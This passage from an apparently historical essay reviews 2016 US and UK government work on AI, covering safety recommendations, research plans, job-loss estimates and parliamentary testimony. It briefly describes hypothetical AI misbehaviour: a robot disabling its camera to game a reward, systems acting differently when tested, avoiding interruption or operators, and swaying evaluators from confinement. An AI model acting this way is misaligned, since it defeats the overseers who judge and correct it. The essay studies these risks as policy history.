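The officials knew that such forecasts had a poor record. They cited a review of 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. Another review had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. This second finding is as good a reason to doubt the forecast in the letter as it is to doubt people who expect general AI soon.

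The committee then described how a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines were far beyond human understanding or control. If these machines also controlled many critical systems, people might lose control of their future or even become extinct. The committee doubted that such an "intelligence explosion" was likely, or even possible, and thought that machines might instead improve gradually after overtaking people.

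The report associated these fears with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders". It contrasted them with a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of intelligent systems as assistants and teammates that operate safely and ethically. This contrast is misleading, because Stuart Russell and MIRI also wanted such systems and worried that nobody yet knew how to build them.

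The committee concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the best AI policies for the near to medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. On that view, the choice of policy depended little on how likely the danger was. The committee held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while investing in research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

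That investment is an exception to the argument. If general AI posed no special danger, much of the research on managing it would be wasted, so a government that took the danger seriously would spend more on that research than one that did not. The committee allowed for some difference by writing that the two sets of policies were "almost exactly the same". The exception matters less if ordinary safety work would also help with general AI.

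### How far present-day work would help

The committee reproduced the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which illustrates them with a housecleaning robot. If the robot's makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might learn to switch off its own camera. Researchers who find a reliable way to prevent this will also learn something about stopping a more capable system from tampering with the information its operators use to judge it.

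Better security would help as well, since a power grid that keeps out human hackers would also be harder for a machine to take over. Methods for explaining the decisions of hiring or sentencing software might one day help people inspect the reasoning of general AI. Agencies that recruited technical experts, as the fifth recommendation urged, would be more likely to recognise a new danger. Privacy rules would help less, because they can limit what governments and companies use AI to find out about people but do little to stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

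Some problems, however, hardly arise in present-day systems. The excerpts that MIRI published include two research topics from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute with no direct counterpart among the five problems. One was "interruptibility", the shutdown problem that MIRI had also raised. A cleaning robot of 2016 did not understand that anyone could switch it off, so its manufacturer had little commercial reason to study the question. The other was how a system could work out what people want without asking them, given that people often behave irrationally.

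Ordinary testing might also fail. At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore argued that the best available way to avoid unintended outcomes was to make a long list of bad ones and write tests for each. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated the need for such tests with a photo-captioning program that was accurate on most photographs but had put a racist label on some pictures of dark-skinned people. Tests of how it labelled faces specifically might have caught the fault. But the method works only for failures that somebody has imagined, and only if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which a system capable of recognising a test might not do.

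Andrew Critch had raised a related concern in his response to OSTP. He wrote that companies that take computer security seriously often spend a large share of their development time trying to break into their own products, and he thought machine-learning researchers did too little of this. His point partly supports the committee, because researchers could acquire the habit by working on existing systems. It also suggests that the style of safety research matters, not only the amount.

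The most serious gap concerns irreversible mistakes. Engineers have made aircraft and bridges safer partly by studying the ones that failed. Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger lies in deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because the results would be unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. They were replying to Oren Etzioni, not the White House, but their argument also applies to the committee's reasoning. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, researchers would need to solve some problems before they had any failures to study.

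The best policy on the speed of AI development might also depend on whether the fears are well founded. The officials wanted faster progress. They reported that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, argued for more, and quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Someone who thought general AI might escape human control could reasonably prefer to wait until safety research had caught up. In 2016, though, the main organisations concerned with long-term risk were not asking the government to slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute held that society should speed up safety research instead of impeding the technology.

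The committee's argument was therefore stronger on regulation than on research. MIRI and its critics both opposed broad regulation, so the government could adopt much the same regulatory policy whoever was right. On research, the choice of problems matters more. The committee's priorities still had some justification, since researchers had no general AI to experiment on and a theory developed without one might turn out to be irrelevant. But Critch and Krueger (2020) later asked, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which principles should direct technical research towards risks to humanity's survival, a question they would have had little reason to raise if ordinary safety work were clearly enough.

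### AI safety engineering

The nineteenth recommendation, which dealt most directly with the control of AI, was that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies should work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The idea had come up repeatedly in Pittsburgh, and AAAI had called for a discipline of almost the same name in its submission.

The officials described how engineering fields usually develop. Talented amateurs first rely on intuition. Skilled practitioners then make products for sale, following accepted rules of thumb. Eventually the field acquires established theory, rigorous methods and formally trained professionals. The officials thought parts of machine learning were still as much an art as a science, because practitioners often found what worked by trial and error and could not fully explain why.

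"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" encouraged AI developers to learn from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. One technique they could borrow was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They could also use verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification describes what people actually need. Value alignment is largely a problem of validation. For example, a hospital scheduling system that shortens its waiting list by cancelling difficult referrals can meet its specification because the specification doesn't describe what people need.

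Designers cannot foresee everything a system will meet outside the laboratory, a problem that affects all these methods and that the Pittsburgh organisers had illustrated with a driverless car. The housecleaning robot might be excellent at detecting dirt and still push a wet mop into an electrical socket. The officials called this a lack of common sense and thought researchers were making only slow progress on it.

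The report also stated that developers "cannot and should not" deploy a system unless they can establish justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It did not limit this principle to narrow AI, and the condition would be very demanding for a general AI that nobody fully understood. But the report proposed no way to enforce it. It addressed its recommendation on safety engineering to professional societies and offered no funding, although AAAI had asked the government to fund the new discipline. Research funding was mainly covered in a separate plan that the council issued the same day.

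### Watching for milestones

If general AI was decades away, officials could leave it mostly alone for the moment, provided that they monitored progress in case it began to arrive sooner than forecast. The tenth recommendation was for the AI subcommittee to follow developments, update a list of milestones and report regularly to senior members of the administration. The eleventh was for the government to watch other countries as well, and the twelfth was for companies to keep the government informed of their progress, including milestones they expected to reach soon.

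During the workshops and related meetings, officials had asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. They got three kinds of answer:

- A single system would handle broader and less structured tasks. One milestone would be a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housework.
- Researchers would find one method that worked where they had previously needed several different ones.
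- Researchers would solve a specific technical problem. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

These answers are based on different theories of how general AI would come about, so a government watching for only one milestone could miss the others. Some milestones are also matters of degree. For example, a translation program might learn a second pair of languages slightly faster because it had already learned the first, and researchers could disagree for years about whether that met the milestone.

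The officials also recommended following the field by surveying experts repeatedly, because changes in their answers over time might be more informative than any single survey. They suggested that forecasting tournaments, in which people earn money for accurate predictions, could produce more frequent estimates, and that trends in patents and publications might help too.

Monitoring could work as a hedge only if the government had the right information and somebody had the authority and a plan to act on it. In 2016 most basic AI research came from universities and companies that published their findings, but the officials recognised that competition might make companies more secretive. Their recommendation to industry was voluntary, and they did not specify what the government should do when a milestone arrived.

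The signal must also come early enough to act on. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, an appeal to the institute's supporters, argues that progress would probably accelerate as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to change the direction of research. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, written to inform charitable funding, raises a similar possibility that rapid progress could leave society unprepared. Nobody could show in 2016 that progress would accelerate this way. But if it might, and if research on control takes decades, waiting for a clear signal is risky even with excellent monitoring.

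### Obama's interview with *Wired*

Obama discussed the same questions in an interview that the technology magazine *Wired* published online the day the report came out. He guest-edited its November issue and had chosen to talk about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT News. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated.

Obama had evidently heard the case for long-term risk. MIRI reported that he answered questions about it and about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also mentioned that he and others had spoken to people such as Elon Musk who worried about superintelligent machines. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security threats. But he saw some sense in looking, as a precaution, for benchmarks that would indicate general intelligence "developing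 on the horizon".

Obama said it might happen in three decades, in five, or never. If it did, he expected future generations to see it coming and "figure it out". The committee's position was similar and also relied on early warning. Obama was more explicit about leaving the solution to his children's or grandchildren's generation, which assumes they would have enough time to find one after the warning.

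### The Stanford study

The officials could also point to a recent and even calmer expert study. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016, after its members had previewed the report in June. AI100's organisers planned to assess the field every five years for at least a century. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel, which was mostly AI researchers, with some specialists in law, economics and policy.

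The panel considered only a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. Each existing system did a particular job and had taken years of specialised work.

They were more worried about an overreaction. They argued that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes could slow its development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe. They wanted more technical expertise in government and more research on fairness, security, privacy and the social effects of AI. The council made several similar recommendations.

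This is good evidence that a group of respected researchers did not regard long-term risk as urgent, but weaker evidence about the long term itself, because the panel's assignment covered only the period up to 2030. The members went well beyond that assignment when they wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". They offered little argument for this in their overview, and most respondents to the survey the council cited expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually.

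The panel was also not wholly independent of the White House's other advisers, so officials who heard similar opinions from the workshops and from Stanford were to some extent hearing from the same people twice. Etzioni and Ryan Calo, who had both spoken at the Seattle workshop, were members. So was Greg Hager, who led the report on the workshop about social good. Eric Horvitz, a keynote speaker at that workshop, sat on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study. None of the 17 panellists listed an affiliation with an organisation devoted to long-term risk.

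### Replies from people concerned with long-term risk

MIRI was pleased with the report, even though the report said that MIRI's main concern should have little influence on policy. In a post on 20 October, MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable". It highlighted the support for research on longer-term capabilities and the officials' use of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a paper on AI predictions that MIRI had published. It hoped the report would lead to deeper and more sustained discussion among researchers. In its November newsletter, MIRI (2016) described the report and Obama's remarks as "a major development".

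MIRI's submission to OSTP helps explain its response, since the officials agreed in general terms with what it had said about both regulation and research. Official recognition was also valuable to a small organisation whose subject many AI researchers considered premature or faintly ridiculous. MIRI's approval does not show that it accepted the claim that present-day safety work was the best preparation for general AI.

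The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists citations in the White House AI reports among the continuing effects of the institute's 2015 open letters, and credits the letters with helping to make AI safety a much more mainstream research topic. The institute was describing its own achievements, so the claim about influence deserves some caution.

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was much less satisfied. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the officials' remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, though he gave no evidence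 for that.

His more useful criticism was about transparency, which the council had recommended for certain systems that states and cities bought with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, because he expected such systems to concentrate intelligence and wealth among the few people who could afford the most powerful ones. He recognised that disclosure might help criminals build dangerous AI, but cited Volkswagen, which had hidden software in its cars to cheat emissions tests, as proof that secrecy is dangerous too. He proposed that the government search for powerful AI systems around the world as it already searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This would have required far more intrusive monitoring than the council's request that companies keep officials informed.

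## The national AI research plan and the report on jobs, October to December 2016

The government published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, on the same day as "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence". The plan set priorities for federally funded AI research, particularly in areas companies were unlikely to fund. The AI subcommittee had asked for it on 15 June, and the officials who coordinate federal computing research set up a task force to write it. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force.

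Companies tend to neglect basic research because the firm that does it bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the results. Those results can also take decades to become useful. The task force traced the foundations of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to the 1960s, more than 30 years before the work had practical results. Apple's Siri began as a Pentagon project to build an assistant that could learn from experience. A company formed in 2007 to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2010.

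### Seven strategies and no budget

The task force set out seven strategies and did not rank them:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research, including research towards general AI.
2. Develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build public data sets and test environments that researchers can share.
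6. Develop standards and benchmarks for measuring AI.
7. Find out how many AI researchers the country needs.

A contest in detecting breast cancer illustrated the second strategy's potential. The best program made errors on 7.5 percent of the images and a pathologist on 3.5 percent. Combining their predictions reduced the error rate to 0.5 percent, presumably because the two tended to make different mistakes.

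The plan reserved no money and gave no agency a research agenda. Each agency was to pursue the strategies as far as its mission, legal powers and budget allowed. The task force recommended that agencies develop a joint framework for carrying out the first six strategies and study the research workforce. It acknowledged that new funding programmes might be necessary. It also suggested a permanent working group on AI research, since no existing group had that job.

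A plan of this kind can still affect spending, though an agency that ignored it would face no penalty. An official who wants to start a grant programme can cite it as an agreed government priority, and OSTP could draw on it when writing the memorandum on research priorities with the budget office. Later administrations kept the plan in use. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) updated it, and a further revision followed in 2023.

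### The case for spending more

The National Science and Technology Council's preliminary estimate of unclassified federal spending on AI research was $1.2 billion for 2016, up from $1.1 billion in 2015. The council argued in its main October report that spending should keep growing.

Its argument was mostly economic. Obama's Council of Economic Advisers had calculated that doubling or tripling research investment in every field would benefit the country overall, because the economy would grow faster. Other studies suggested that existing investment was between a quarter and half of the best level for growth. The officials doubted that the government could afford such an increase in every field, so they proposed concentrating on those with high returns, including AI. Research agencies reported that AI researchers could make good use of a significant increase. Researchers also wanted steadier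 funding, because major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to reach industrial maturity and enthusiasm for AI had collapsed before. The task force added that the United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning.

The thirteenth recommendation accordingly called for "a steady increase" in public and private spending, but gave no amount or date. The economic evidence was stronger for research in general than for AI. That evidence also did not show how to divide the money between making AI more capable and making it safer, and the officials did not report how much of the $1.1 billion went to safety. Yet their reasoning about neglected research applies at least as well to safety, since a company that finds a way to prevent accidents helps many people who are never its customers. Anthony Aguirre had made a similar point in his response to OSTP.

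### Safety and security

Like the main October report, the fourth strategy called for assurance that an AI system is safe and under control before it is widely used. The National Science and Technology Council listed difficulties already raised in the workshops and submissions, such as untested situations, learning after release and badly specified goals. It also noted that differences in how people respond to a system can affect its safety.

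The task force wanted more research in five areas, the first of which was making AI systems explain their results. Many deep-learning systems give a result without a reason, which is of limited use to a doctor who must justify a diagnosis. Some other methods provide an explanation automatically. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions that a person can read. But such methods are generally less accurate, so a hospital that wants explanations might have to accept less accurate diagnoses.

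The task force used a car's manual controls as an example of something complex that people trust. Drivers can see how the controls work and believe what they indicate. The controls can be evaluated and respond as the driver intends, and the driver can recover control after a problem. Recovering control is also central to long-term risk, but the task force discussed it here as a matter of good design and operator training.

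The third area was new methods of verification and validation. The task force thought that systems operating on their own for long periods might have to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. NASA already had a program that learned from data what normal operation looked like and flagged departures from it, and had used it on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing a version on a military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times as much in maintenance and delays. A monitor like this can catch a failing valve, but it might not flag a system that was running normally while pursuing the wrong goal.

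The fourth area was protection against attack. Besides breaking into a computer in the usual ways, an attacker can contaminate the data an AI system learns from, or make small changes to an object so that the system misidentifies it. For example, people might wear prosthetics to fool face recognition. AI could also help defenders. In August 2016 the Pentagon's research agency had held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws on their own.

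### Systems that rewrite themselves

The task force covered the fifth area, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", in two sentences. It wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", which means that the software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. This creates a problem for all the methods above, because a test of one version may reveal little about the version that it writes next. The task force proposed four kinds of research:

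- **Self-monitoring** would check that a system still behaved consistently with its designers' original goals. In its chapter on ethics, the task force described a design in which one program acts and another assesses its actions. This helps only if the first program cannot rewrite the second.
- **Confinement** would prevent the release of a system while people evaluated it. They might run it on a computer with no internet connection, for example. But evaluators have to look at what the system produces, and a very capable one might use that to influence them.
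- **Value learning** would let a system infer what its users want, which Bostrom's institute had also proposed as a research topic. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may badly want to stop smoking, so the system could not simply go by people's choices.
- **Resistant value frameworks** would come with a mathematical proof that the system could not lose its values by modifying itself.

The task force did not discuss how these would fit together. Value learning and resistance to change could conflict, since a system that learned slightly wrong values and then protected them would be harder to correct. Still, a federal research plan now included what were recognisably the concerns of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. On safety, the task force cited the research agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter, a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from general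 AI, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Whether the October documents conflict

On the day the plan came out, the Committee on Technology advised that concerns about general AI should have little impact on current policy. It is odd that the same council called for research on machines that rewrite themselves. Michael Garris belonged to both groups, as co-chair of the AI subcommittee and a member of the task force.

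One explanation is that the committee had made an exception for research on advanced systems and how to manage them, and the task force suggested what that research might be. A less convincing explanation is that the committee was discussing regulation while the task force was discussing research. The task force did state that it was not setting policy on the research or use of AI, but the committee's recommendations covered research as well as regulation, and a decision about which research to fund is a policy.

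Much of it would be useful even if general AI never arrived. Security specialists already isolate suspicious software before letting it run, and a household robot would benefit from working out what its owner wants. Of the four proposals, only the proof that values survive self-modification had little obvious use in the systems of 2016. The plan therefore mostly fits the committee's claim that the best policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

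The documents were also easy to reconcile because neither committed any money. A government that took long-term risk seriously would have had to decide how much of its research budget to spend on it, which would have given officials who disagreed about the danger something to argue over. The plan gives some idea of officials' priorities. The task force's passage on achieving general AI, which it thought would require a sustained research effort, was roughly twice as long as its passage on long-term safety.

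### The report on jobs

The main October report had only one page on employment and left the rest to a separate study. That study, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), appeared on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. Jason Furman, Holdren, Megan Smith and the heads of the president's economic and domestic policy councils signed it.

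The White House economists began with the problem that productivity was growing too slowly. Output per hour in the United States had risen by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995, but by only 1 percent a year in the decade after 2005. The economists welcomed AI because it might reverse this slowdown, though they could not yet find a large effect on productivity in the statistics.

The economists were less confident that everyone would benefit. In the nineteenth century, machines had often replaced skilled craftsmen and created work for people with less training, but computers had mostly made educated workers more valuable and eliminated routine jobs such as filing. The economists expected AI to have the same effect as computers in the near term. They also cited evidence that people who lose their jobs when a plant closes or moves may still earn at least 10 percent less a decade later.

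### Why the estimates ranged from 9 to 47 percent

The economists reported two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk over the next decade or two. Frey and Osborne estimated 47 percent, and Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 9 percent in a 2016 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

The gap arises mainly because Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations, while the OECD researchers assessed the tasks that make up each job. Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers and software can handle most bookkeeping. Frey and Osborne's method would count all 100 jobs as at risk. If 80 of the bookkeepers spend much of the week advising clients or sorting out disputes, the OECD method would count only the other 20. On the task-based view, AI will change many jobs but eliminate relatively few.

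The task-based method better reflects how employers use machines, but both the 9 percent and 47 percent figures measure only exposure to automation and leave out the new jobs it may create. Jobs can also disappear when software does only half the work, if an employer then needs half as many people.

The economists noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. If 47 percent of jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, the loss would be about 0.6 percent every three months, a tenth of the usual rate. But these losses could be harder for workers to recover from, because a cashier whose shop closes can normally look for work at another shop, but not if every shop has stopped hiring cashiers. The economists accepted that much would depend on how fast the losses came and how concentrated they were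 in occupations that are hard to leave.

Both studies found that the risk was greatest for people with the least education and pay. The OECD researchers estimated that 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. The White House economists applied Frey and Osborne's results and reported that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The accompanying chart labels the same numbers as median probabilities of automation, which is a different measure, so they are better evidence that lower-paid jobs face more risk than of the exact share of jobs affected.

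### Driving jobs

The economists' own estimate was that driverless vehicles might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. They began with occupations that consist largely of driving. For each one, they used job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology to judge what share of the jobs was at risk, then multiplied that share by the number of jobs.

| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
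|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers for ride-sharing services | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

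School bus drivers have a low share because they also look after children, and somebody would still have to do that on a driverless bus. The economists left out people such as travelling salespeople, who drive a lot but could do other work while the car drove itself. They did not subtract any new jobs from their estimate, and they warned that the changes could take years or decades.

Heavy-truck drivers make up more than half the total, so the estimate depends largely on how many of their jobs are judged to be at risk. If only half were, the lower figure would fall from 2.2 million to about 1.7 million. The economists were particularly concerned about truck and delivery drivers because these drivers earned more than other workers with the same education and might not find equally good pay elsewhere.

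### What the economists proposed

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* recommended three strategies for the government: investing in AI, educating and training people for future jobs, and helping workers who lose their jobs while making sure everyone shares in the gains.

The education strategy included better preschools and two free years of community college. The United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on helping people into work through measures such as training and job-search assistance, while the other OECD countries averaged 0.6 percent. The economists calculated that raising the main federal training budget from $3 billion to $18 billion would pay for 2.5 million more people to retrain each year, at $6,000 each. The existing programme trained about 175,000.

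*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* called for stronger unemployment insurance, which then reached fewer than one in three of the unemployed. It also supported wage insurance, which would replace up to half the pay that displaced workers lost by taking lower-paid jobs. Its other proposals included a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and heavier taxes on capital. It opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, an idea raised in the responses to OSTP. Furman thought a universal basic income meant giving up on keeping people in work, when the real difficulty was matching them with the jobs that automation would create.

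Many of these were existing Obama policies, and the economists acknowledged that most would be important even without AI. This made the advice sensible despite the uncertainty about AI, like the Committee on Technology's advice on general AI. It also meant carrying out the advice depended on ordinary politics. A court had already blocked one of the measures, an extension of overtime pay to 4.2 million people, and most of the rest would be up to Congress and the next president.

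In a short discussion called "The End of Work?", the economists wrote that if AI could replace most human labour, society might need some way to distribute income other than paying people for their work. They called this speculative and included it to encourage discussion. Their covering letter described human-level AI within 20 years as "unlikely", whereas the October letter had called it "very unlikely". They did not explain the change or consider whether people could keep control of such machines.

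### The share of attention

The White House gave far more attention to employment than to long-term risk. The main texts of the three reports total about 120 pages. About 46 of those pages cover jobs and the economy, while three or four cover general AI and its control, including the October passages on milestones. Page counts are a rough measure, but officials also gave jobs a separate report and set a deadline for it.

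## The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2017

While OSTP was organising its workshops, the Commons Science and Technology Committee was trying to find out what the British government thought about AI. As part of a series of "evidence checks", it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government could not produce one. The committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) gives this as the reason for the inquiry. The inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, a week after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*.

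The committee invited written evidence on the future of jobs and skills, whether Britain was making good use of the technologies, research funding, and the social, legal and ethical issues. It did not ask about general AI by name. It received 67 submissions, mostly from companies, universities, learned societies and individuals. One came from a group of 61 primary-school children, who most wanted robots to help disabled people move and walk. Twelve witnesses answered questions at two hearings, on 24 May and 28 June, the same days as OSTP's workshops in Seattle and Pittsburgh.

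Nicola Blackwood, a Conservative, chaired the committee until July, when she became a health minister. Tania Mathias then took over as interim chair. The committee agreed its report on 13 September and published it on 12 October, the same day as the White House's main report.

### What witnesses told MPs about general AI

Blackwood opened the first hearing by mentioning Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, later apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film. Jennings doubted this would trouble anyone in the room during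 their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth.

Philip Nelson, who chaired the umbrella body for Britain's research funders, was confident for a different reason. He thought proper regulation could prevent such scenarios. But a few minutes earlier Jennings had told MPs that scientists did not know, in general, how to verify a system that keeps adapting, and Nelson had called this a fundamental problem. A regulator cannot enforce a safety standard that nobody knows how to test, so Nelson's reassurance depended on research that scientists had yet to do.

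Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence later that day. He told MPs that in several surveys the average AI expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they understood the technology better than outsiders did. The survey figures are hard to reconcile with Jennings's assurance, because many people in the room could expect to be alive in 2050. Jennings was talking about machines escaping control, not just about general AI arriving, but his reason for the assurance was that nobody knew how to build anything like such machines.

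Cotton-Barratt agreed that the technology was probably decades away, but he still wanted more people to study how to understand and check advanced systems. He said such research would be premature for most technologies, because it gets easier once there is something to experiment on, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large. He advised legislators to leave the long-term questions open for now and to write rules that would still work if AI became much more capable, because rules tend to stay in place once people have organised themselves around them. He suggested, as one principle, that a person should have a meaningful part in any sufficiently important decision.

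Chris Green, a Conservative MP, asked Cotton-Barratt how anyone would go about value alignment. He replied that researchers were still drawing up agendas for the problem. He said it might be easy or hard, and warned the government not to assume it would be easy. When another MP asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt said the data ethics council the government was already planning was probably enough for a few years.

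Michael Osborne, the Oxford researcher who had estimated with Carl Benedikt Frey how many jobs machines might take over, appeared at the second hearing. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for that day records him calling general AI "a very distant prospect". He thought recent progress had come less from fundamental advances in algorithms than from applying existing methods to narrow tasks with plenty of data. When Mathias asked whether anyone could build an intelligence aligned with human values, he answered that the difficulty was understanding what those values were. Machine learning had advanced on problems with clear right and wrong answers, which the question of what people want from life does not have.

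Osborne was therefore sceptical about timing but took the underlying problem seriously. He testified again in January 2023, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), this time with Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* reported that Cohen told MPs superhuman AI "could kill everyone".

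### DeepMind and Microsoft

No one from DeepMind testified at either hearing, but the company sent written evidence, which raised the possible use of AI in weapons that act without human control and how this might affect global stability. On 6 June three members of the committee visited its London office and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit covers AlphaGo, ethics, safety and the company's work with hospitals. On safety, it mentions "safe exploration", which means letting a system learn by trial and error without trying anything dangerous. The note does not mention general AI, although DeepMind's founders had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter the year before.

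Dave Coplin, Microsoft's "chief envisioning officer", gave evidence for the company. MPs questioned him about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in March 2016 and withdrawn after 16 hours because users had taught it to make hateful remarks. Coplin said its designers had been so absorbed in the technical achievement that they had not imagined anyone would abuse it. A similar Microsoft chatbot in China had held more than 40 million conversations without this problem, so the company had little warning.

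Tay was narrow AI, and Microsoft could switch it off. But it had learned from conversation, as its designers intended, with a result they would never have wanted. When Blackwood asked how far Microsoft had got with checking systems that keep learning, Coplin said he was not very familiar with that area.

### What reached the report

The committee devoted one of the report's 99 numbered paragraphs to general AI. It said that general AI did not yet exist and that people disagreed about when it might arrive, or whether it was possible. It quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever", but did not comment on it.

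The committee made little use of the evidence it had received on the subject. Price had offered it "the long view" in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote as a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre studies threats to humanity's survival. The committee cited his submission once, in a footnote, to support the statement that nobody had developed general AI. It quoted Cotton-Barratt several times on subjects such as transparency and medical privacy, but left out his survey figures, his advice on durable rules and his comments on value alignment.

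Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that Britain led the world in research on "more general and powerful artificial intelligence" and its effects on society. The committee quoted his words about British leadership but applied them to the governance of robotics and AI in general, and then concluded that Britain was "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI". Its main examples were the Oxford and Cambridge centres that studied long-term risk, yet it made no recommendation about that risk.

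Blackwood asked three panels of witnesses how close general AI was. Most who answered thought it was far off, and a committee that relies on evidence had reason to follow them. Mathias took the same view when the report came out, saying in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the machines in *Star Wars*.

### Safety, transparency, bias and accountability

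The committee's main safety concern was how to check that a system works as intended. The UK Computing Research Committee and AAAI, the scientific society that had also written to OSTP, sent a joint response saying they wanted developers to be able to prove, test and measure the safety and reliability of AI systems before deploying them. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, warned that no clear method existed for checking systems whose behaviour changes over time. Osborne thought researchers had contributed to the problem by focusing on small performance gains and treating the interpretation of their algorithms as secondary. He criticised deep learning in particular, because he considered it harder to verify than some other methods.

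The committee's most direct reference to the control of advanced AI was a sentence about a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics. Many learning systems adjust their behaviour to maximise reward. If an operator stops a warehouse robot whenever it goes near a staircase, the robot earns less reward when the operator is watching, so it may learn to avoid the operator instead of the stairs. The researchers wanted to let people interrupt a system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had raised the same problem with OSTP. The committee cited the DeepMind work as an example of progress in verification and did not mention its importance for general AI.

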